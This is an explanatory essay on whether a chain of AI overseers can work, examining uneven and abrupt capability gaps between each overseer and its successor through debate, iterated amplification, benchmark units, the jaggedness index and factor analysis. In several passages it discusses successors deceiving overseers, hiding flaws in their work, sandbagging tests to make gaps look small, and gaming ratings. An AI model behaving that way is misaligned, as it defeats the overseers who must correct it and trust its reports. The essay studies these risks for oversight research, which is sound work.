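# Uneven capability gaps and the premise that each AI overseer is only slightly weaker than its successor

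## The plan in which each AI oversees a slightly stronger one

Companies that build AI systems have to check whether the systems behave as people want, and correct them where they do not. People still do much of this work by reading a system's answers, rating them, and feeding the ratings back into training. Many researchers expect AI systems to become far more capable than the people who check them. One plan for that time is a chain of overseers. People first make one AI system trustworthy. That system helps to train and check a slightly more capable one, which then helps with the next. An *overseer* is the person or AI system that trains, checks or monitors another AI system. Its *successor* is the next, more capable system, which the overseer has to check.

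The plan is attractive because no overseer ever has to deal with a system far more capable than itself. Critics dispute the premise that each successor is only slightly stronger. AI abilities grow unevenly and sometimes abruptly, so a successor that is slightly stronger than its overseer overall may be far stronger at deceiving it, or in a field the overseer does not know.

### Why people cannot check everything

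An AI system can produce more work than people have time to read, but a harder problem is that people may lack the expertise to judge it. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a person who asks an AI system for a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Someone who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot give the system a rating that would improve its next report.

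In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh sorts the tasks people might want AI to do into those they can do themselves, those they cannot do but whose results they can judge, and those they can neither do nor judge. Ansh thinks these categories should not be read as a ranking from easy to hard. Designing a secure cryptographic protocol may be just as difficult as research on AI safety, and if people are better at judging the protocol, that may only be because they have put more work into cryptography so far. What an overseer can check depends on what it has learned as well as on its general ability, which is one reason to doubt that a single number can describe the overseer.

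Poor checking also does active harm, because training pushes a system toward whatever earns a high rating. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave an example from the board game Go in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If developers train a Go program only to beat one opponent of fixed strength, it soon learns moves that work against that opponent and nobody else, and a strong player then easily beats it. A weak overseer is like the fixed opponent. If an answer can look good to the overseer without being good, a system trained for long enough will tend to learn to give that answer.

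Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, define artificial superintelligence as a system that surpasses all humans across all domains. This is the extreme case of the capability gap, since a human overseer would be weaker than the system in every domain. They define superalignment as the problem of aligning such a system with human values.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge who could not have answered it alone. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes the goal as pitting the systems against each other until only a manageable piece of the problem remains. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* illustrates the idea with an eight-year-old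 who has to hire someone to run a company and gets the candidates to criticise each other, which leaves the child less to verify. Many of these methods use the supervised system, or a copy of it, as part of the oversight. They also rely on the hope that verifying an answer is generally easier than producing one.

### From one overseer to a chain

People first align a system roughly as capable as they are, which means getting it to pursue the goals they want. This system then oversees a slightly stronger successor. It rates the successor's answers during training, tries to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and watches the successor at work. If the successor passes, it oversees the next system in the same way. People directly judge only the first system, so their judgment reaches later systems only through what each overseer passes on.

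Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in their essay "AI is easy to control" that even superhuman AI would stay more controllable than humans are, since "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next". They saw no obvious level of capability at which the process would have to stop. Byrnes (2023) answered the essay at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope has since gone further than the essay and told the podcaster Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved".

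The premise that each AI overseer is only slightly weaker than its successor is most explicit in an online reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Both the book and the reply appeared in September 2025. The reply's central claim is that each generation of AI only has to align a slightly more capable successor, never one vastly smarter than itself, so the alignment problem need not get much harder as capabilities rise. On this view, the first AI can be fairly modest, and one that people could trust with research tasks of about a year's length would probably be enough to start the process.

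Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected that starting point in the book. In their view, an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to outdo humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such a system before solving alignment. The argument for the plan resembles a mathematical induction, with a base case (some first system is trustworthy) and a step (a trustworthy system can produce a trustworthy successor). Yudkowsky and Soares were disputing the base case. The objection from uneven abilities is about the step, so one can accept the base case and still raise it.

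The step also requires a successor that can be trusted to oversee the next system, which takes more than safe behaviour while monitored. Monitoring a successor closely enough to prevent a catastrophe while it does useful work would be valuable, but it would not make the successor fit to oversee anything. Every AI system above human level might behave well only until it gets tasks too hard for people to check. If so, a chain that relied on containment alone would give oversight of the next system to one that nobody has reason to trust.

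OpenAI's superalignment project was the best-known institutional version of this plan. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Superalignment Problem*, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike named the problem in July 2023 and said that no one knew how to solve it. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member, still favoured a similar approach, but he worried about the pace in Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment*. He thought developers might go in less than a year from recognisably human-level systems, for which descendants of current techniques would mostly work, to vastly superhuman ones that pose a fundamentally new technical problem. There could then be very little time between small steps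 in capability, and someone would have to be willing to stop at each step long enough to check it.

The idea persisted after the team ended. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving in June 2026 how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind meant to deal with misaligned superintelligence, he named training that gives models a good character, a lot of monitoring, and some version of scalable oversight in which models supervise themselves as they get stronger. He thinks this mixture could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. If a perfectly aligned superintelligence could go back in time and supervise its own training, he said, the training would go fine, but developers have to use slightly weaker models, or the same model at an earlier stage, to guide the stronger one. On whether that works, he said, "We just don't know." The interviewer, Tom Reed, summed up Irving's complaint about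 the evidence by saying that existing experiments stop being informative once models become better than their human supervisors.

Defenders of the chain have a partial answer to the problem of order. A successor starts out weaker than its overseer and stays weaker for most of its training, so the overseer can instil good values early and afterwards only has to keep them in place. This helps if those values survive the later growth in ability. It helps much less if new abilities give the successor new ways to get undeserved ratings without the overseer noticing.

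*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) contains the text of a debate on scalable oversight between Irving and Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky opened by saying that superalignment is more or less beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. So Irving's uncertainty about weaker overseers does not come from thinking the whole problem is out of reach.

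### Plans that make the overseer stronger first

Some plans never put a weaker overseer in charge of a stronger system. The best known is iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI.

The method starts with a person, H, and an AI model, W. H receives a task that is too hard for either of them, splits it into subtasks, gives each subtask to a copy of W, and combines the results. Ansh writes the whole team as Amp(H, W), where "Amp" stands for "amplified". Developers then train a new model to imitate the answers of the team. The new model takes the place of W, H works with copies of it, and the cycle starts again:

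W₁ imitates Amp(H, W₀), W₂ imitates Amp(H, W₁), W₃ imitates Amp(H, W₂), and so on.

A single copy of W₀ may be unable to follow a three-hundred-page safety report, but thirty copies reading ten pages each, with a person combining their findings, might manage it. W₁ then learns to give in one step the verdict that this team reached slowly. W₁ is stronger than a single copy of W₀, but its overseer is the whole team, which in the pure form of the method is at least as capable as W₁.

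Ansh defines scalable oversight as the attempt to make the overseer stronger than the system it oversees, and adds that this advantage has to persist as the system improves. Ansh distinguishes it from weak-to-strong generalization, in which the overseer stays weaker and researchers hope that a strong model trained on its imperfect labels will outperform them. In one hybrid of the two that Ansh sketches, the model that imitates Amp(H, W) is stronger from the start, and developers add noise to the labels in the hope that it learns something more robust than a copy of the team.

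The overseer is slightly weaker than its successor in some plans but not in others, so the objection from uneven abilities must differ between them. Against amplification, the objection is that the team of copies may not be ahead of its successor on every ability that matters. Extra copies help with work that can be divided into parts, and some defenders of the chain make the related argument that the labour available for oversight grows with capability. But if one copy cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw in a cryptographic protocol, thirty copies may all miss it.

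In *Paul Christiano*, his conversation with Patel (2026), Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope he described is that AI systems will work out the solution while AI progress is speeding up. This again depends on whether people can trust AI systems that are not yet superintelligent to work on the ones that will be.

### Four premises and a conclusion

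Proponents tend to state the argument for the chain in a sentence or two. Assuming the first system is trustworthy, the full argument is as follows.

1. *The small-step premise.* The overall gap between overseer and successor, meaning the difference between them on a single summary measure of capability, is small.
2. *The evenness premise.* A small overall gap means a small gap on every ability that oversight depends on.
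3. *The tolerance premise.* Oversight succeeds when those gaps are small.
4. *The visibility premise.* If a gap were large, the overseer would notice.

Conclusion: each overseer can reliably oversee its successor, so trust in the first system extends up the chain.

These labels are not established terms, and most writers on either side do not separate the premises. The small-step, evenness and tolerance premises would be enough for the conclusion if they held at every link. The visibility premise is needed because they may fail at some links, and an overseer that does not notice a large gap will approve the successor. If it does notice, it can raise the alarm, and developers can stop, train an intermediate system or bring in other help.

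An AI overseeing a slightly stronger one may be like an auditor who is slightly less able overall than the accountant she audits. She is a little slower with figures and knows a little less tax law, though she writes better, and any general test of professional skill would score the two close together. But she is far worse at spotting forged invoices than he is at making them. The audits go well as long as he is honest, but if he starts to forge, they still come out clean. The evenness premise has failed, and so has the visibility premise, because a clean audit looks the same to her whether or not he is forging.

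The comparison fails in several ways, some of which favour the human auditor and some the AI overseer. A human auditor can ring the supplier to ask about the invoice, and a court can punish the accountant. The auditor also did not train the accountant, whereas an AI overseer's ratings shape its successor, so each forgery the overseer passes trains the successor slightly towards forging. But an AI overseer can show its successor the same invoice a thousand times with small changes, or examine the successor's internal computations, and no auditor can do anything like that to an accountant.

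Critics usually deny the evenness premise. They grant that the successor is only slightly stronger overall, but argue that the average hides a large lead in some area, such as deception or a specialised science. Critics who stress abrupt change deny the small-step premise if they expect capability as a whole to jump, and the evenness premise if they expect one dangerous ability to appear suddenly while the rest improve gradually. The two sides also dispute how to measure capability, and until they settle that, they can disagree about whether a given step was small.

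Someone can accept that the steps are small and even but still reject the tolerance premise, by arguing that oversight also fails across small gaps, or fails a little each time. If each handover independently had a 98 percent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through ten handovers would be about 82 percent, and through thirty-four about 50 percent. Critics of the visibility premise point out that overseers learn about a successor mainly by testing it. A successor that deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, can make a large gap look small.

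## How the size of a capability gap is measured

The small-step and evenness premises both depend on how people measure how much stronger a successor is than its overseer. Researchers test AI systems in great detail, but mostly to find out which system is better. Anyone building a chain of overseers also needs to know how much better each successor is, and at what.

### One score or a list of abilities

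A single score puts all systems in one order, so a system that scores 150 ranks above one that scores 147. A capability profile lists a system's level on each ability, and one profile ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every ability. Often each of two systems is ahead on at least one ability. Their profiles are then incomparable, and we can't say which system is stronger without deciding how much each ability counts.

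Suppose an overseer scores 60 at coding, 60 at cryptography and 60 at concealment, and its successor scores 66, 54 and 69. With equal weights, the successor averages 63, 3 points ahead of the overseer. If cryptography gets four-fifths of the weight and the other two skills split the rest equally, the overseer is about 3 points ahead instead. On concealment alone, the successor leads by 9 points, three times the equal-weight gap.

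A small average gap can hide a much larger gap on a single ability. If twenty abilities count equally and the successor is nowhere weaker than its overseer, an average gap of 1 point allows a gap of 20 points on one ability. If the successor is weaker on some abilities, the average sets no limit on the gap elsewhere, because losses cancel gains. A small average gap therefore doesn't imply that the gaps are even. If the evenness premise is true, it is because AI abilities happen to rise together, which researchers can check.

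### Whether each gap is larger than the last

The small-step premise has its own measurement problem, which came up in a late 2025 dispute in the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks current models are mostly well aligned and that people can still understand what they do by reviewing it directly. He expects alignment to get much harder once people can't. A commenter called Adrià responded by arguing for a chain of AI overseers, stressing how small each step is.

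Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance, but he objected that AI progress is "a smooth exponential". In that case, the gap between one model and the next keeps widening, and each overseer has a harder job than the one before.

Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), asked what units Hubinger was using. Since the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, the commenter asked why we shouldn't call the logarithm "capability" and say that the gaps are constant.

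The exponential in question is probably the one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The paper introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. If four successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the gaps between them are 1, 2 and 4 hours, but each gap is one doubling. If the horizon starts at h hours and each generation multiplies it by r, generation n has a horizon of h·rⁿ. The gap to the next generation is then h·rⁿ(r − 1) hours, which grows without limit, but on a logarithmic scale it is always log r.

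The ECI commenter preferred two other scales, on which progress already looks linear. Elo, the rating system from chess, converts wins and losses into ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about 10 to 1. The website LMArena rates language models in a similar way, using users' votes between pairs of answers. If each new model leads the last by the same number of Elo points, users prefer the newer model equally often in every generation. The commenter had the impression that the top ratings had risen roughly linearly over time, but by less and less per release because releases had become more frequent.

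The ECI combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model ranks as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark ranks as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It doesn't use release dates or assume anything about how capabilities change over time, so the straight-line rise in scores isn't built into the method.

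The commenter also tried to derive a constant gap from METR's exponential trend. A task twice as long as the older model's horizon can be split into two halves. The older model has a 50 percent chance of completing each half, and so a 25 percent chance of completing both. The newer model, whose horizon is twice as long, has a 50 percent chance of completing the whole task. These percentages are the same for every doubling, which looks more like a constant gap than a growing one.

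Hubinger replied that people can't always split a task like this, and that the task at issue is overseeing a system smarter than the overseer. He also pointed to revenue from AI systems, which grows exponentially and seems to him to reflect how much human work they can do. Adrià compared capability to loudness, where sound pressure can multiply many times over while a listener hears equal steps. Another comment gave the example of computer chess, where hardware became 100 to 1,000 times faster each decade while Elo ratings rose by about 400 points.

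The straight lines have also become steeper. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, which roughly doubles the slope on a logarithmic scale. So the yearly gap has probably grown, even in the commenter's units. The commenter expected the lines to steepen further eventually, once AI systems speed up AI research.

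The gap between an overseer and its successor depends on the time between them as well as the yearly rate of progress. OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024 and its o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI scores them at about 142.7 and 147.1. If OpenAI had waited a year after o1 to release its next model, the step would have been around three times as large at the same rate of progress. Developers can make the steps smaller by training or saving more intermediate versions and having each one check the next. Whether each overseer is only slightly weaker than its successor is therefore partly up to developers, as long as they are willing to run the extra checks. Each added version also adds a handover that might go wrong.

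### Which unit would track the difficulty of oversight

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure can determine how large a step in AI capability is. That would require a measure with true intervals, where each additional unit is always the same amount of improvement, as each additional degree Celsius is the same amount of warming.

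The ECI shows why this is hard. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the equation

score = logistic(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88 percent comes out 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27 percent comes out 1 unit below it. The gap between the two is then 3 units. But this number comes from the choice of curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores as well and give different gaps.

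Lewis concedes that using another standard curve would not change the broad results much. He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the current leading models. Benchmarks and models therefore develop together, and a change in one can look like a change in the other. He thinks this might explain why the ECI and the time horizons both sped up in 2024. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, the scores show only the order of the models.

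Measuring the gap in raw hours of time horizon works no better. Hardly anyone believes that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but Lewis notes that it would have been if capability were proportional to time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

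It seems to follow that "the gaps are growing" and "the gaps are constant" are neither true nor false until someone says what the unit is for. Here the unit is for oversight, so equal gaps should mean equally hard oversight. One could build such a unit directly by having the successor hide a flaw in its work, giving the overseer a fixed amount of time and computing power to look for it, and recording how often the overseer succeeds, since the odds of success are what matter to a chain of overseers.

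This is one of the few areas where an Elo-like scale would have real intervals. Lewis accepts such scales for games, with some reservations, because being good at a game is nearly the same thing as winning it. He rejects them for most other purposes: beating another model at coding with odds of 1,000 to 1 doesn't make a model a thousand times better at coding. Catching a successor that is trying to hide something is a contest with a winner, so it is closer to chess than to coding. (Whether Elo really predicts the results of oversight is a separate question, which needs experiments.)

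LMArena votes and benchmark scores don't measure how well an overseer catches hidden flaws in its successor. Even if each generation's lead over the last stays constant on either measure, overseers could catch more, fewer or the same number of hidden flaws with each generation. The ECI commenter therefore had a good reply to Hubinger's argument that exponential progress implies growing gaps, but had not shown that oversight stays equally hard.

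Hubinger's case for measuring the gap in raw hours has some merit. If a successor does jobs that would take a person eight hours, where its predecessor did four-hour jobs, there may be twice as much work to check. For people checking by hand, the workload would grow with the number of hours rather than its logarithm, and Hubinger says that Anthropic still relied heavily on human review to catch alignment problems. The case is weaker for AI overseers, because their capacity for work also grows with each generation.

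### The jaggedness index

Researchers have put more effort into measuring how uneven AI abilities are relative to humans than relative to other AI systems. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to make the comparison with humans. It defines a model as jagged if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern. By this definition, a model equally far above people at everything is perfectly smooth.

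For each task i, they take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ, and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ, a measure of how much people differ from each other. The result is a z-score. A z-score of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person. They then clip the result at a limit C, for instance 3, so that a vastly superhuman score on one task doesn't swamp the rest:

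z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)).

The list of clipped z-scores is the model's *jaggedness profile*. The *jaggedness index* J is the standard deviation of that list,

J = √[(1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²],

where N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores. J is 0 for a smooth model and larger the more its levels differ from task to task.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two versions of Google's Gemini and two tests: the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. They mean the example to illustrate the method and don't endorse these tests.

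| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Rise in z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 0.30 |
| Visual reasoning | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 1.49 |
| Average z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 | about 0.9 |
| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 | |

The index fell by about 0.6, so Gemini became smoother. This happened because its lead over its predecessor was uneven, with a gap in visual reasoning five times the gap in mathematics. If the new model had improved by 0.9 on both tasks, the index would have stayed at 1.50. Apart from the effects of clipping, the index can change only when a successor improves more on some tasks than on others.

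The index can stay constant from overseer to successor even when the gaps between them are uneven. If an overseer has z-scores of 2 and 0 on two tasks and its successor has 1 and 3, both have an index of 1. The successor is ahead by 1 on average, but it is behind by 1 on the first task and ahead by 3 on the second. Testing the evenness premise therefore requires subtracting the overseer's score from the successor's on each task and comparing the differences.

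Clipping also erases differences above the limit. With the limit at 3, an overseer four standard deviations above the average person and a successor eight above both get a 3, so the measured gap is zero. The limit is reasonable for Morris and colleagues, who mostly want to compare models with people. But a chain of overseers is meant for systems far above people, where clipping would hide the largest gaps. Tests have ceilings too. The AIME has only 15 questions, so the highest possible z-score is about 2.5, and Gemini 3 Pro could not have led its predecessor by more than about 0.5, however good it was at mathematics.

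When AI's abilities become more even by catching up where people are ahead, people may also have less to contribute to oversight. The average person beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at visual reasoning, so a person working with it could supply an ability it lacked. Gemini 3 Pro beats the average person on both tests. Two commenters under Hubinger's post disagreed about how much this matters. Adrià cited an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, managed to supervise a stronger model. The other thought it had probably worked because people and AI systems have complementary skills, and saw no reason to expect the same benefit once AI is broadly more competent. Adrià expected the skills to stay complementary. That seems unlikely to help with verification, because people who are worse than an AI overseer at everything can still save it some work but will not notice a flaw it has missed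 for lack of ability.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may need people to get it past its weak spots, and that it arguably poses a lower risk of escaping human control than a smooth one. Jaggedness relative to humans may therefore be good for safety even though unevenness between overseer and successor is bad for it, which is another reason to measure the two separately.

### How far abilities rise together

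The best evidence that capability gaps are even comes from factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that, applied to AI, the method splits the variation in models' scores into a part that the benchmarks share and a part specific to each. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities, one in which a single general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common, and another in which every benchmark measures a separate ability, so a model's math score doesn't help predict how well it follows instructions.

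A single general factor explains most of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70 percent, with up to two further factors that exceed chance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, and notes that the figure in human studies is typically 40 to 60 percent.

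Even in creative work, one factor explains most of the variance between models. *AGC-Bench* (2026), published in July, covers 83 models in six creative domains and puts the figure at 81.5 percent, which hardly changed when story-writing was left out. Earlier work was more mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found several factors. The largest, comprehension, explained only 33 percent of the variance that the tests shared.

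These numbers are high enough to show that AI abilities are related, but they describe a whole population of models, from weak to strong. When models differ enormously in general ability, that difference far outweighs any differences specific to one ability. An overseer and its successor are assumed to differ only a little in general ability, so differences specific to each ability matter much more to the gap between them.

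A rough calculation indicates the size of this effect. Suppose the general factor explains 75 percent of the variance in every ability, and the remaining 25 percent is independent from one model to another. Suppose also that the successor leads by 0.2 standard deviations on the general factor. Its expected lead on any one ability is √0.75 × 0.2, or about 0.17 standard deviations. The independent parts add a random difference with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71. The successor would therefore be behind its overseer on about 40 percent of abilities. Among ten abilities, its largest lead would typically be about 1.3 standard deviations, seven times the average lead. These assumptions exaggerate the effect somewhat, because part of the remaining 25 percent is test noise rather than real differences in ability. Still, the gaps between neighbouring models can be very uneven even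 when a general factor explains three-quarters of the variance.

*DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, contains contrary evidence. On its reasoning benchmarks, 46.3 percent of the variance came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. A typical such deviation was about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while models typically differed from the overall average by only about 6 points. Mathematics, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to seemed to be different capabilities. This may not contradict the factor studies. If the models in *DEPART* were closer to each other in general strength than those in the factor studies, general strength would explain less of the variance. The same would apply to an overseer and its successor, which are also close in general strength.

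Some of the other counter-evidence is weak. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. That figure may come from as few as five models, because the analysis includes pairs of benchmarks with that little overlap, so it isn't strong evidence that the two abilities are separate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between 1 August and 18 October, the estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

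These figures show that the performance of OpenAI's agents varies across tasks, but they don't show how much the gap between one generation and the next varies. Some tasks may simply be harder for anyone. The direction of the difference is mildly encouraging for oversight, since watching a training run for problems is part of an overseer's job, although the problems in a training run aren't deliberately hidden.

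OpenAI also compared its agents over time. EconoTimes reports that between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are nearly equal in percentage points, at 23 and 22, but they differ as ratios, since the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and rose to 2.7 times its earlier level on the longer ones. The problem of units therefore applies to each separate ability as well. OpenAI adds that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise may not be due to capability alone.

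### What automatically checked training does to the profile

Part of the unevenness probably comes from how developers train models. In one common method, a model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. For code, the program runs tests on each solution instead. Nobody has to read the solutions, so developers can repeat the process on a very large scale.

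For many abilities, no program can check the result, such as whether a policy report is misleading or an experiment was worth running. Developers have to rely on ratings by people or other models, which are slower or less reliable, or hope that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. Training therefore targets some abilities intensively and others only indirectly. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable rewards may make models' abilities more uneven for this reason, while more or different data in the earlier stages of training may make them more even. They do not test this hypothesis.

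In a chain of overseers, the gap in each subject depends on how the successor's training differs from its overseer's. If the developer uses the same mixture of training for both models but gives the successor more of it, the successor's abilities may all improve in roughly the same proportion. If the developer doubles only the training on tasks that can be checked automatically, most of the successor's lead will be in mathematics, code and skills that carry over from them. The overseer might then judge its successor's essays quite well but miss a subtle error in its code.

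The evidence only partly fits this explanation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, tentatively reports that open-ended research remained difficult for the leading agents, as expected. But OpenAI's agents did worst at writing a kind of code, and code is often used in automatically checked training. Passing tests may be weak evidence that a program will work well inside a large system used by millions of people. The Gemini example doesn't help settle the question, because a program can check the answers to both the AIME and the visual puzzles.

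### Whether successive models share their peaks

Defenders of the chain can reply that most discussion of jaggedness is irrelevant here because it compares AI with people. Morris and colleagues themselves call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". AI looks jagged next to people because it learned in a different way. Successive models from one developer learn in much the same way, often from similar data and on similar training tasks, so they should have the same strengths and weaknesses. Subtracting one model's profile from the other's should then remove most of the jaggedness.

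This is a good reply, and adjusting the earlier calculation shows how much it could matter. That calculation treated the specific parts of the two models' abilities as independent. If they instead have a correlation of 0.9, the random difference on each ability shrinks from 0.71 standard deviations to √(2 × 0.25 × 0.1), or about 0.22. The successor's largest lead among ten abilities would then typically be about 0.5 instead of 1.3. That is still three times the average lead, but an overseer might cope with it.

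The results for the two Gemini models give the reply some support. Relative to people, both models were better at mathematics than at visual reasoning. The newer model's leads over its predecessor on the two tasks, 0.30 and 1.49, have a standard deviation of about 0.6, while its leads over the average person, 2.29 and 0.47, have a standard deviation of 0.91. The gap to the predecessor is therefore more even in absolute terms, but it is also smaller on average. In both cases the standard deviation is about two-thirds of the average lead, so in proportion to its size, the gap to the predecessor is just as uneven as the gap to people. Two tasks are far too few to conclude much, but developers could repeat the calculation with every benchmark on which they have tested two successive models.

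Even if the reply is right, it doesn't cover the start of the chain, where people oversee the first AI system and face the full unevenness of its capabilities. Similarity between models also has a drawback, because models with the same weaknesses may have the same blind spots and make the same mistakes. The reply also depends on developers continuing to train models in the same way. Reasoning models departed from earlier methods, and an overseer from before such a change may have a very different capability profile from its successor.

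## Abilities that appear abruptly

Training extra models between an overseer and its successor works best if abilities grow gradually. Some AI abilities seem to appear abruptly, but people use "abruptly" to mean three different things.

An ability can jump with scale, staying near zero as developers train larger models, or train one model for longer, and then climbing steeply. It can jump between releases, when a company's new model is far better at something than its last one. It can also arrive earlier than forecasters expected. One can happen without the others. For example, if performance rises smoothly with scale and a company makes its next model a hundred times larger, the ability will jump between releases but not with scale, and a forecaster who extrapolated the curve won't be surprised.

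Jumps between releases directly threaten a chain of overseers, because each overseer has to check whatever its successor can do, whether or not anyone predicted it. Jumps with scale make the problem harder to fix. If an ability improves smoothly with model size, developers can add overseers of intermediate size, but if it is missing at one size and present at the next, some overseer will lack an ability that its successor has. When a jump is a surprise, developers mainly lose the chance to prepare, for instance by holding the successor back until they have a better overseer.

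### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers usually call an ability *emergent* if it appears abruptly as models are scaled up. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term. It defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use the word for any ability that nobody trained a model to have, but such an ability can develop gradually.

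Researchers plotted published test results against the amount of computation used to train each model. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

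In one case, GPT-3 failed a test of word meaning even at its largest size, and its developers wrongly suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and 540 billion parameters. But the next smaller PaLM had only 62 billion, so the results don't show how steeply performance rose between those two sizes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), traced many of these jumps to the way researchers had scored the answers. A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many tests give credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting L tokens right is

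accuracy ≈ p^L.

Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of mistakes | Chance of getting all 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The average number of mistakes falls steadily as the model becomes more accurate at each step. But the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then rises sharply, from 12 to 54 percent as accuracy per step goes from 0.90 to 0.97. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. On 100 questions, a model with an accuracy of 0.70 per step would almost certainly score zero, and researchers might conclude that it lacked the ability.

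Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Of the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a suitable cutoff for success.

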